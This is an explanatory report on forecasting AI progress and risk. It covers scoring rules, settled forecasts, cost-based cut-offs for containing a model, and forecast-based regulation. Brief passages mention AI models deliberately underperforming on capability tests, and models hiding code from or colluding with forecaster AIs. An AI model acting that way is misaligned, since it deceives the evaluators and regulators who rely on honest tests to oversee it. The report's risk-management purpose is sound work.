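To make that precise, they used effective compute, the computing power that older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. If a company doubles its computing power and also develops algorithms that need half as much, effective compute grows fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In the simple feedback model, the pace triples after 16 months if f is 1.2 but only after 56 months if f is 1.05, so a forecaster's answer depends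 greatly on f, which nobody can yet measure.

METR (2025) reports a median forecast of 20% among specialists and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. That result would therefore remove most of the disagreement, mainly by raising the superforecasters' estimate. Assuming that AI would beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks had little effect, because many participants already expected that by 2027. A company that wants early warning of a research acceleration should invest in month-long tests, although they are slow and expensive.

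The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The specialists generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do everything people can, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. Because the pilot was tiny and the specialists weren't representative of the field, the participants' reasons are more informative than their medians.

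AI researchers expressed more concern in interviews. Of the 25 whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 23 thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called this a severe and urgent risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). But a researcher can agree that an explosion could happen whether they put the chance at 2% or 80%.

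Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate from an earlier set of interviews that the pace of AI progress could rise by a factor of 2 to 20. Most of that range would be too fast for ordinary planning. If safeguards take six months to build, a factor of 2 means preparing for a year of progress at today's pace, and a factor of 20 means preparing for ten years.

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on what would happen if automated research triggered an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, an Israeli news report, summarises their argument that a single organisation could gain control of the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They expect that within the next few years AI will automate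 research projects that now take months.

The signatories worry mostly about structural effects. New means of attack could appear faster than countries can build defences, people who no longer do the research could lose track of what the systems can do, and whoever leads could gain enough power to start an arms race. They recommend compulsory reporting on research progress, independent auditors inside the companies, limits on how much models may improve in a given period, and emergency plans. The signatures of senior people at two of the companies racing to automate research are notable, but they don't show that an explosion in AI progress is likely, and the paper's title is a question.

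In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He argues by analogy with the sudden run of mathematical results described earlier. Deep learning researchers have missed simple ideas for years, so a tireless AI might find many of them at once. He credits automation with only a smaller part of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

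The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but it is weakest for the experiments that limit the pace of AI research. A computer can often check a proof in minutes, whereas a new training method has to be tested in experiments, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Pachocki concedes that his field depends more on experiments. He also thinks that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up if pretraining accelerates as much as it could. If he is right, companies would have to hold back some progress. A sensible forecaster would give his scenario a probability well above zero for 2027, and would raise it sharply if AI-designed training methods began to outperform human-designed ones at full scale.

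### Catastrophe risk and restrictions on release

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has estimated how much faster progress would add to the danger. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

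| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the risk is more than twelve times as high by 2030 and five times as high by the later dates. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed the increase mainly to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one on this scale occurred.

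These figures give a rough estimate of the structural risk from a single decision. Suppose that letting a model work on its successor raises the chance of rapid rather than slow progress by one percentage point. The chance of catastrophe by 2050 then rises by 0.01 × (5% − 1%), or 0.04 percentage points (one in 2,500). Since a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, the expected loss is more than 300,000 lives.

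Nobody knows how to estimate the one percentage point used in the calculation, and a rival might bring about rapid progress anyway. The panel compared two possible worlds that could differ in more than the speed of AI progress. For example, a breakthrough that makes progress fast might also make AI easier or harder to control. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of faster progress, which the institute planned to cover in its next survey.

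The panel expected less dramatic harms too. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the experts expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. They also gave a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. That forecast depends on how governments use AI for surveillance and censorship, so no test of a model could have produced it.

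Governments may respond before any of this happens. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to powers that the EU gained in August 2026. Those who expected a late one thought that voluntary restraint would make restrictions unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

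The government directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models came two days after the survey closed. It didn't count under the institute's rule because the company had already released them. The institute needed a precise rule, but a company planning a release should also consider orders that come after launch, since one that arrives a week after launch disrupts its business about as much as one that arrives a week before. A government worried about the pace of AI research should consider whether an order covers internal use, because restricting only the public release leaves the developer free to use the model to build the next one.

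## Checking forecasts against what happened

A company that plans its safeguards around a forecast needs to know how accurate such forecasts have been. A single result rarely shows this. If a panel gives a model a 30% chance of breaking into 15 networks and the model does it, the panel may have underestimated the model, or 30% may have been a good estimate. The company has to look at many forecasts together and needs a way to score them.

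### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so about one in five of the events they gave a 20% chance should occur. But a well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Someone who knows that one model in ten crosses a threshold can answer 10% every time and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which model it is. Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. If a panel makes 100 independent forecasts of 1% and none of the events occurs, the panel may have put the danger ten times too high, or it may be right, since events with a 1% chance would produce that result 37% of the time.

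A scoring rule combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The main alternative is

logarithmic score = −log(probability given to what actually happened),

with natural logarithms. Lower is better under both rules. The table scores three forecasts that a dangerous ability will appear.

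| Forecast | Brier, if it appears | Logarithmic, if it appears | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Someone who exaggerates a danger to get attention will score worse over many questions.

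The logarithmic rule suits forecasts of rare disasters better than the Brier score does. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 2% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier penalty for this mistake is 0.019², or 0.00036, the same as for saying 51.9% when the true chance is 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for the first mistake is more than 50 times as large as for the second. The larger penalty suits containment decisions because a risk of 2% may call for much stronger precautions than one of 0.1%.

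Under the logarithmic rule, a single miss can outweigh years of good forecasts, and anyone who answers zero and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score. The scorer should set a minimum probability beforehand and publish both scores. Neither score measures how much harm a mistake does, so the company still has to weigh a missed danger against a needless delay.

### Forecasts that have settled

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the coming year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of them as fairly junior, with some experience of AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

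Three of the crowd's forecasts concerned OpenAI's own danger ratings. The median chance of a higher rating was 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The crowd's average Brier score was (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or 0.26, and its average logarithmic score was 0.72. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25 and 0.69. These were the questions closest to a containment decision, but three are too few to show that the crowd would do worse than that again.

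The crowd did better on test scores. The table also includes a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted how well the best model would do in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The last column compares the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), of the result with the odds of the forecast.

| Test | Median forecast | Result | Odds of the result compared with the forecast |
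|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% | at least 33% | 3.0 times |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 2.8 times |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 times |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 times |

Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming problems, which the panel's median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. But the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The jump from one model to the next therefore looks larger than the advance in what AI as a whole could do. In an earlier study, though, the institute found that both specialists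 and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests.

In spring 2026 the panel's experts also expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 3.1 hours in May, or about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces. METR has since found that models such as GPT-6 Astra complete week-long tasks about half the time. Mythos's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is up to eight hours. The forecast will probably prove too low, unless the institute excludes results from METR's new tasks.

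Forecasters did worst on some of the abilities that matter most for containment. The 62% forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and the trend-based forecast of 66% by Pimpale and colleagues was also much too low. Epoch AI found that some forecasters had ignored the trend, while others had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. On biology, many had correctly doubted that models would invent new threats but had wrongly assumed that models couldn't help beginners much. The experts who expected models to reach the virology threshold only after 2030 also underestimated them.

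Some forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were too low and others were too high. The crowd expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### How AI 2027 has fared

Some well-known forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group has since compared the scenario with actual events. For instance, the scenario's leading company reached a $500 billion valuation two months after publication, while OpenAI took six months. On that measure alone, progress was about a third as fast as predicted.

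AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best model would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The group preferred to average by category, which gave 58% to 66%.

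In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as a working figure. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the group had dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system also moved later for a time, from about 2031 in early 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. That question hasn't been resolved, so the move shows only that forecasters changed their minds.

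In November, METR estimated that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive of their models. If the estimate is right, that forecast scores at least 3.2 under the logarithmic rule. The estimate may be wrong, since METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

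Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion from different data. By his calculation, models complete 80% of real tasks only up to a length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, over 100 times shorter than the scenario implied. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. So in the same month, *AI 2027* looked five months too slow by one measure and far too fast by another. It had warned that tests and real work might differ, but the size of the gap is a good reason to name the measure before making the forecast.

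### Whether any group was reliably better

In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 made bolder predictions than the rest but were about as accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though chance could explain the difference.

Individual rankings are no more conclusive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, came second in the survey, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third. The organiser of the 2026 survey, commenting on the essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from the rankings because there were so few questions. The survey had 11 questions, and one was void because OpenAI had dropped the risk category it covered. If one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%, it takes about 180 independent questions for the expected gap between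 them to reach twice its standard error.

Forecasters with strong records can still be surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz himself wasn't surprised by METR's result and thought others should have changed their minds months earlier. But a forecaster who always expects fast progress will look prescient whenever progress is fast, so one such success is weak evidence of skill.

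Longer records exist, but not always in a useful form. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Because the predictions had no stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether being right 48% of the time was a good result. It would be excellent for predictions given a 30% chance of coming true and poor for predictions given an 80% chance.

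The evidence therefore doesn't support handing a containment decision to any one group. But a company can score its panel's members on each question once the answer is known, and after a few years it may have enough results to weight their forecasts by past performance, as Cooke's method does.

### Why containment forecasts are hard to score

A forecast that triggers containment may prevent the harm it predicted. Suppose a panel correctly estimates that each of 100 models has a 10% chance of causing serious damage without precautions, and the company responds each time with precautions that cut the chance to 1%. About one model will cause serious damage instead of ten, so the panel could seem to have exaggerated the danger tenfold even though its forecasts were right.

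As with the question about the 20 networks, the usual remedy is to make the forecast conditional. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, because its members had disagreed about whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. The condition makes the forecast clearer, but if companies slow down, nobody can score it. Likewise, a company whose panel estimates the harm with and without containment will observe only one of those outcomes. If it contains the model, it can still count the attempted break-ins that the sandbox or the monitors stopped, which gives some evidence about the harm without containment.

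Vague thresholds make it hard to agree on whether a forecast has come true. In its November filing, Anthropic treated its doubling rule as not yet met. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's findings as showing that the company had already met it. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company would also soon publish its own analysis of where it stands against the threshold, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that finds it has crossed a threshold takes on costs and scrutiny, so it has an incentive to interpret the evidence in its own favor. Outsiders can't easily check its analysis, partly because METR's report is heavily redacted. McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that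 explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the explanation also benefits Anthropic commercially.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an outside scorer can do under such limits. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, although they can't repeat the analysis. This matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

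Companies could remove much of the difficulty by recording dated predictions before training starts and filing them with an outside body. If a prediction is secret, the company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which hides the contents but will no longer match if anyone changes a word. After the tests, the outside body compares the predictions with the results and publishes only the average score. A result such as "thirty forecasts, average logarithmic score 0.45" would help the public judge how far to trust the company's forecasts while giving rivals almost no information about the model.

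The predictions should cover test results as well as harms, because containment doesn't change how many of 20 secret networks a model can break into. The company in the earlier example gave a 22% chance of 10 or fewer, 46% of 11 to 14, and 32% of 15 or more. If the model breaks into 13 networks, the logarithmic score is 0.78, where lower is better. If it breaks into 16, the score is 1.14, slightly worse than the 1.10 for calling all three ranges equally likely. Every model produces test results, so a record builds up much faster than it would from disasters.

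### How wide the ranges should be

The settled test forecasts give a rough guide to how far off the next one could be. Their largest errors, measured in odds, were a factor of 3 when progress was faster than expected and 1.7 when it was slower. The company expects its next model to succeed on 13 of the 20 networks, or 65%, which is odds of 1.86. Dividing those odds by 1.7 gives a success rate of 52%, and multiplying them by 3 gives 85%. The company should therefore consider anything from about 10 to 17 networks plausible, a range that extends further above the forecast than below it.

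Even that range is too narrow for a decision about a severe danger. With only five past forecasts to go by, there is about a one-in-six chance that the next result will exceed its forecast by more than any of the previous five did, assuming that forecasters' errors follow the same pattern. If a model that broke into 19 networks would overwhelm the sandbox, the company shouldn't dismiss that possibility just because 19 lies outside the range.

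A central forecast that is too low does more harm than a range that is too narrow. The typical error in the table equals 7.6 index points in the company's model, compared with the five it assumed. Using the larger figure raises the chance of 15 or more networks only from 32% to about 35%. But the odds in the results averaged about 1.5 times the forecast odds, and correcting the central forecast by that much raises the chance to about 55%. Five results from panels don't justify applying the whole correction to a trend, but a company forecasting hacking skill should check whether the full correction would change its decision.

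Forecasts of time horizons need even wider ranges, because horizons depend so much on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt admits he had expected horizons to be about four times as long on tasks with easily checked answers as on METR's tasks. The ratio now seems to be about 20, and he considers well over 100 plausible. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Someone worried about hacking should plan around the longer horizons, because success at hacking is often easy to check.

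Forecast dates can move by years within weeks. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers went from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives that year or only if it doesn't. For a containment decision, that means starting slow work, such as securing model weights, in time for the early date, while keeping measures that are expensive to maintain easy to relax.

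Forecasts of effects on people and society should have the widest ranges. Specialists who forecast how much AI would speed up experienced programmers got even the direction wrong, and forecasts of rare disasters have no comparable track record. A 1% estimate of one might reasonably mean anything from 0.1% to 10%.

### The dispute over forecasting research

Some critics think forecasting's record doesn't justify its funding. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that effective altruists and rationalists became enthusiastic about forecasting and made it part of their culture, although it hasn't proved very useful. The essay's author was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction-market site, and would gain status if people valued forecasting more. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that even organisations that promote forecasting rarely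 change their decisions because of it. On this view, better forecasts won't solve the problem because nobody with power uses them.

In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. One public example is a call for better AI benchmarks by the funder Coefficient Giving, which the institute's forecasts helped inspire. The chief executive also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, another defender argues that anyone who dismisses forecasting because it shifts a decision by only one or two percent should be just as sceptical of most other research.

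The critics have the stronger argument about evidence. Nobody can assess a claim that forecasts secretly influenced decisions, and influence wouldn't show that the decisions improved. But their case is mainly against funding forecasting as a field, and is much weaker against forecasts tied to a particular decision. A company whose safeguards take six months to build has to act on some expectation about its future models, and nobody can score that expectation unless the company writes it down.

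A company can also test whether forecasts are useful. Executives write down which containment measures they would choose before seeing each forecast, then record what they chose after seeing it. If the forecasts don't change any choices over 20 models, the company should ask the forecasters different questions or stop commissioning forecasts. If they change three choices, an outside reviewer can examine those cases and judge whether each change was an improvement.

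## Deciding whether to contain a model

When deciding whether to contain a model, the company has to consider the forecast chance of harm, how severe the harm would be, and the downsides of delay. A 1% chance may be acceptable if the harm would be modest and delay would have serious downsides, but may be far too high if the harm would be enormous and delay would have few downsides.

### A cut-off for containment

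Let p be the chance that a model causes a certain harm if the company releases it normally, L the loss from that harm, C the cost of containment, and r the share of the loss that containment averts. The expected costs are

without containment: p × L

with containment: C + (1 − r) × p × L

Containment is cheaper when the loss it averts, r × p × L, exceeds C. So the company should contain the model if

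p > C ÷ (r × L).

Suppose containment would cost $1 billion in lost sales and slower research, and would avert 80% of a $100 billion harm. The cut-off is then 1 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 1.25%. Suppose also that the five expert estimates in the earlier example, which ran from 0.1% to 20%, were for the probability of this harm. Their median (1%) is below the cut-off, so using it would lead to release. Their geometric mean of odds (1.4%) and mean (5.3%) are above it, so using either would lead to containment. A change in the cost of containment can also change the decision. If containment cost $1.2 billion, the cut-off would be 1.5%, and using the geometric mean would lead to release too.

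Companies usually have intermediate options. Suppose a staged release, in which only trusted customers get the dangerous abilities, costs $0.3 billion and averts 60% of the loss. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

| Chance of harm | Normal release | Staged release | Full containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

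Staged release has the lowest expected cost when the chance of harm is between 0.5% and 3.5%. Full containment costs $0.7 billion more than staged release and averts another 20% of the $100 billion loss, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 3.5%.

### What a forecast is worth

The same invented figures show how much a company should pay for a forecast. Suppose the company can only release the model normally or contain it fully, and believes that 1% of models like this one would cause the harm. Without a forecast, it should release the model, because the expected cost of release is $1.0 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for containment.

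Suppose a forecasting team warns the company about 80% of the models that would cause the harm and 10% of those that wouldn't. The company contains a model only after a warning.

| Model and forecast | Chance | Cost in this case | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, warning | 0.8% | $21 billion | $0.17 billion |
| Harmful, no warning | 0.2% | $100 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Harmless, warning | 9.9% | $1 billion | $0.10 billion |
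| Harmless, no warning | 89.1% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 100% | | about $0.47 billion |

The forecast cuts the expected cost from $1.0 billion to about $0.47 billion, so it is worth up to $0.53 billion to the company. About 12 in 13 of the team's warnings would be false. The company should still act on them, because the chance of harm after a warning is 7.5%, six times the cut-off.

Missed dangers are much more expensive here than false alarms. If the team caught only 40% of harmful models, the expected cost would rise to $0.78 billion, while doubling its false alarms would raise the cost only to $0.57 billion. The company would benefit from acting on warnings until false alarms reached about 64%, provided that executives kept taking them seriously. However, the forecast would be worth nothing if the company had initially put the risk at 0.01%, because a warning would have raised that estimate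 only to 0.08% and the company would have released the model anyway.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that a loss of $100 billion is exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. This is a poor assumption if society can't recover from the larger loss. For human extinction, no dollar figure makes sense, and an infinite L would lower the cut-off to zero, so the company would have to contain every model forever. Irreversibility is one reason companies single out certain dangers. In 2025, OpenAI limited its tracked categories to abilities whose harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. For the worst of these harms, it may be better to set a maximum acceptable probability than to price the loss.

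A release can also be irreversible, so waiting has a value that the rule omits. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The developer's version was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate. In the invented example, suppose the company could hold the model for a month at a cost of $0.1 billion and use the time to obtain the forecast. The expected cost would be $0.57 billion, compared with $1.0 billion for releasing the model immediately, so waiting would be better even though the initial risk of 1% is below the cut-off.

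The rule also needs numbers that may not be available. If containment might avert 30% to 90% of a loss of $20 billion to $200 billion, the cut-off could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. A company that distrusts its probabilities could instead compare the worst mistake it could make with each choice. Containing a harmless model wastes $1 billion, whereas releasing a harmful one costs $79 billion more than containing it. To avoid the larger mistake, the company would contain the model. But by the same reasoning it would contain a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of harm, so it still needs some estimate of the probability.

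Finally, the people who pay for containment often aren't the people it protects. Suppose the company would bear only 5% of the $100 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own cut-off would then be 1 ÷ (0.8 × 5), or 25%. For any risk between 1.25% and 25%, the company would gain by releasing a model that society should want contained. In September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to reassure governments about their models. The people deciding whether to delay a release therefore had an unusually large amount of money at stake.

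### Choosing a trigger

Executives can't redo this analysis every time a test result arrives, so they need to agree on a trigger in advance. In the earlier example, a model needed stronger containment if it could break into at least 15 of 20 secret networks. The central forecast was 13 networks, with a 32% chance of 15 or more. Whether to contain the model depends on whether the trigger is based on the central forecast or on the probability of reaching 15.

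| Trigger | Example of a rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | Contain if the central forecast is at least 15 | Don't contain |
| Safety margin | Contain if the central forecast is at least 12 | Contain |
| "Cannot rule out" | Contain unless the chance of 15 or more is below 5% | Contain |

A point forecast is easy to explain, but it ignores uncertainty. If the threshold for containment is 15 networks, a model forecast to reach 14 would not be contained, even though it has a roughly 40% chance of reaching 15.

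A safety margin allows for that error without requiring anyone to state a probability. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins wide enough to cover the uncertainties, and describes a case in which Google used one. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning threshold for hacking. The company thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Google had measured the current model and was forecasting the next one, which is how a margin should work. But a margin is wasteful if progress stalls just below the critical level and the company keeps paying for protection it doesn't need.

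"Cannot rule out" requires the company to show that the model is safe enough to leave uncontained. It is the most cautious of the three but also the easiest to apply inconsistently, because people disagree about how much evidence is enough to rule something out. Attaching a number, such as the 5% in the table, would fix that.

A company can use the cut-off rule to set the probability that triggers containment. The company in the earlier example chose to isolate its model if the chance of 15 or more networks exceeded 25%. With a cut-off of 1.25%, that trigger makes sense if a model with this much skill has a 5% chance of causing the loss and a less skilled one has almost none, since 25% × 5% is 1.25%. If the more skilled model had a 25% chance of causing the loss, the trigger should drop to 5%.

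### How long a test takes to find a danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to decide how wide the margin should be. They place all dangers on one scale, here from 0 to 10, and assume that tests can miss a dangerous ability but never report one that the model lacks. The testers' estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is never above the true level and usually lags behind it. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, then

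chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − e^(−k × d),

where d is how far the model has passed the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. One step past the threshold, the chance is 86% if k is 2 and 39% if k is 0.5.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and let the danger rise by one unit per time step. They compared sensitive tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, then repeated the comparison with hardly any testing above level 6, as might happen if testers lacked the resources to write harder tests. Their numbers are illustrative.

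| Tests | Average lag when testers detect the crossing | Chance of missing it altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | 0.5 steps | close to zero |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| Sensitive, but sparse above 6 | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| Weak, and sparse above 6 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The last row has a shorter average lag than the second, although its testing is worse, because the average includes only crossings that the testers detect. With so few hard tests, they either detect a crossing early or probably never detect it. A company that reported only its average lag would seem to have improved. Whenever a company raises its threshold, the new threshold may fall in the range where the company has few tests, and the chance of a miss there exceeds 80%.

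To have safeguards ready on time, the company has to allow for both the lag and the time it takes to build them:

safety margin = rate of progress × (detection lag + building time).

Suppose each step takes two months and the safeguards take six months, or three steps, to build. With the sensitive tests, the margin is 1 × (0.5 + 3), or 3.5 units, so work on the safeguards should start when the tests detect a danger of 1.5. With the weaker tests, the lag for such a low alarm averages nearly two steps, which raises the margin to about five units. The alarm level would then be zero, so the company should start building immediately, based on a forecast, without waiting for any test.

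The model leaves out several things that would make detection slower or less useful. An AI model might deliberately underperform, and Bova and colleagues note that some dangerous abilities could give it a reason to. They also warn that a company under deadline pressure may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then devote its effort to justifying the dismissal. A short lag doesn't help in that case, which is a reason to agree on the trigger before setting a launch date.

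### Regulation tied to forecasts

A company that bears only part of the loss will set the risk level that triggers containment too high, so some people want regulators to set it. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run a group of AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would estimate the probability of particular disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. A high enough probability would halt further frontier development while people audited the company. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed lower for a fixed period.

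The forecast is conditional on resuming development because a forecast of the risk during a pause would fall as soon as the pause began, and development could then restart even though nothing else had changed. The fixed period also keeps a company from repeatedly stopping and restarting as the estimate moves above and below the limit.

Abaluck specifies the questions as precisely as a prediction market would. In one example, OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 without stronger biosecurity safeguards before June 2028, and forecasters predict whether access to the model will substantially contribute to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. Because nobody could score enough questions like this, the forecasters would also predict frequent outcomes such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

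AI forecasters can update their estimates daily, which no human panel could do. But in Abaluck's analysis of ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, the best language models of 2025 and 2026 were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. The human results date from July 2024, so Abaluck had to adjust for differences between the periods. Abaluck would therefore supplement the models with superforecasters until the models matched them. Access to a company's files might give the models an advantage, but nobody has tested that.

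The proposal has serious practical problems. A company might conceal evidence, so Abaluck would fine companies that do, revoke their authorization to train models, and bring criminal charges. The models inside the company might hide code from the forecasters, or the forecasters might collude with them. Abaluck would use several forecasting models of different origins and keep their identities secret, but concedes that these measures won't catch everything. Companies would also worry about their secrets leaking, so the forecasters would run in isolated environments and output only probabilities and sealed explanations. Any system that could read the research of every leading company would be a very attractive target for spies, and would need some of the strongest containment in the industry.

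Abaluck writes that a chance above 10% of human extinction within a year would require immediate action, but he doesn't give the most important number, the lowest risk that would. He also suggests that regulators might summarise several risks by the largest one. That would considerably understate the total risk, since five independent disasters with a 1% chance each give a 4.9% chance of at least one. The forecasts assume that development continues as planned, so they can show that some action is necessary but not which action would reduce the risk most. To compare actions, a regulator would need an estimate of r for each one.

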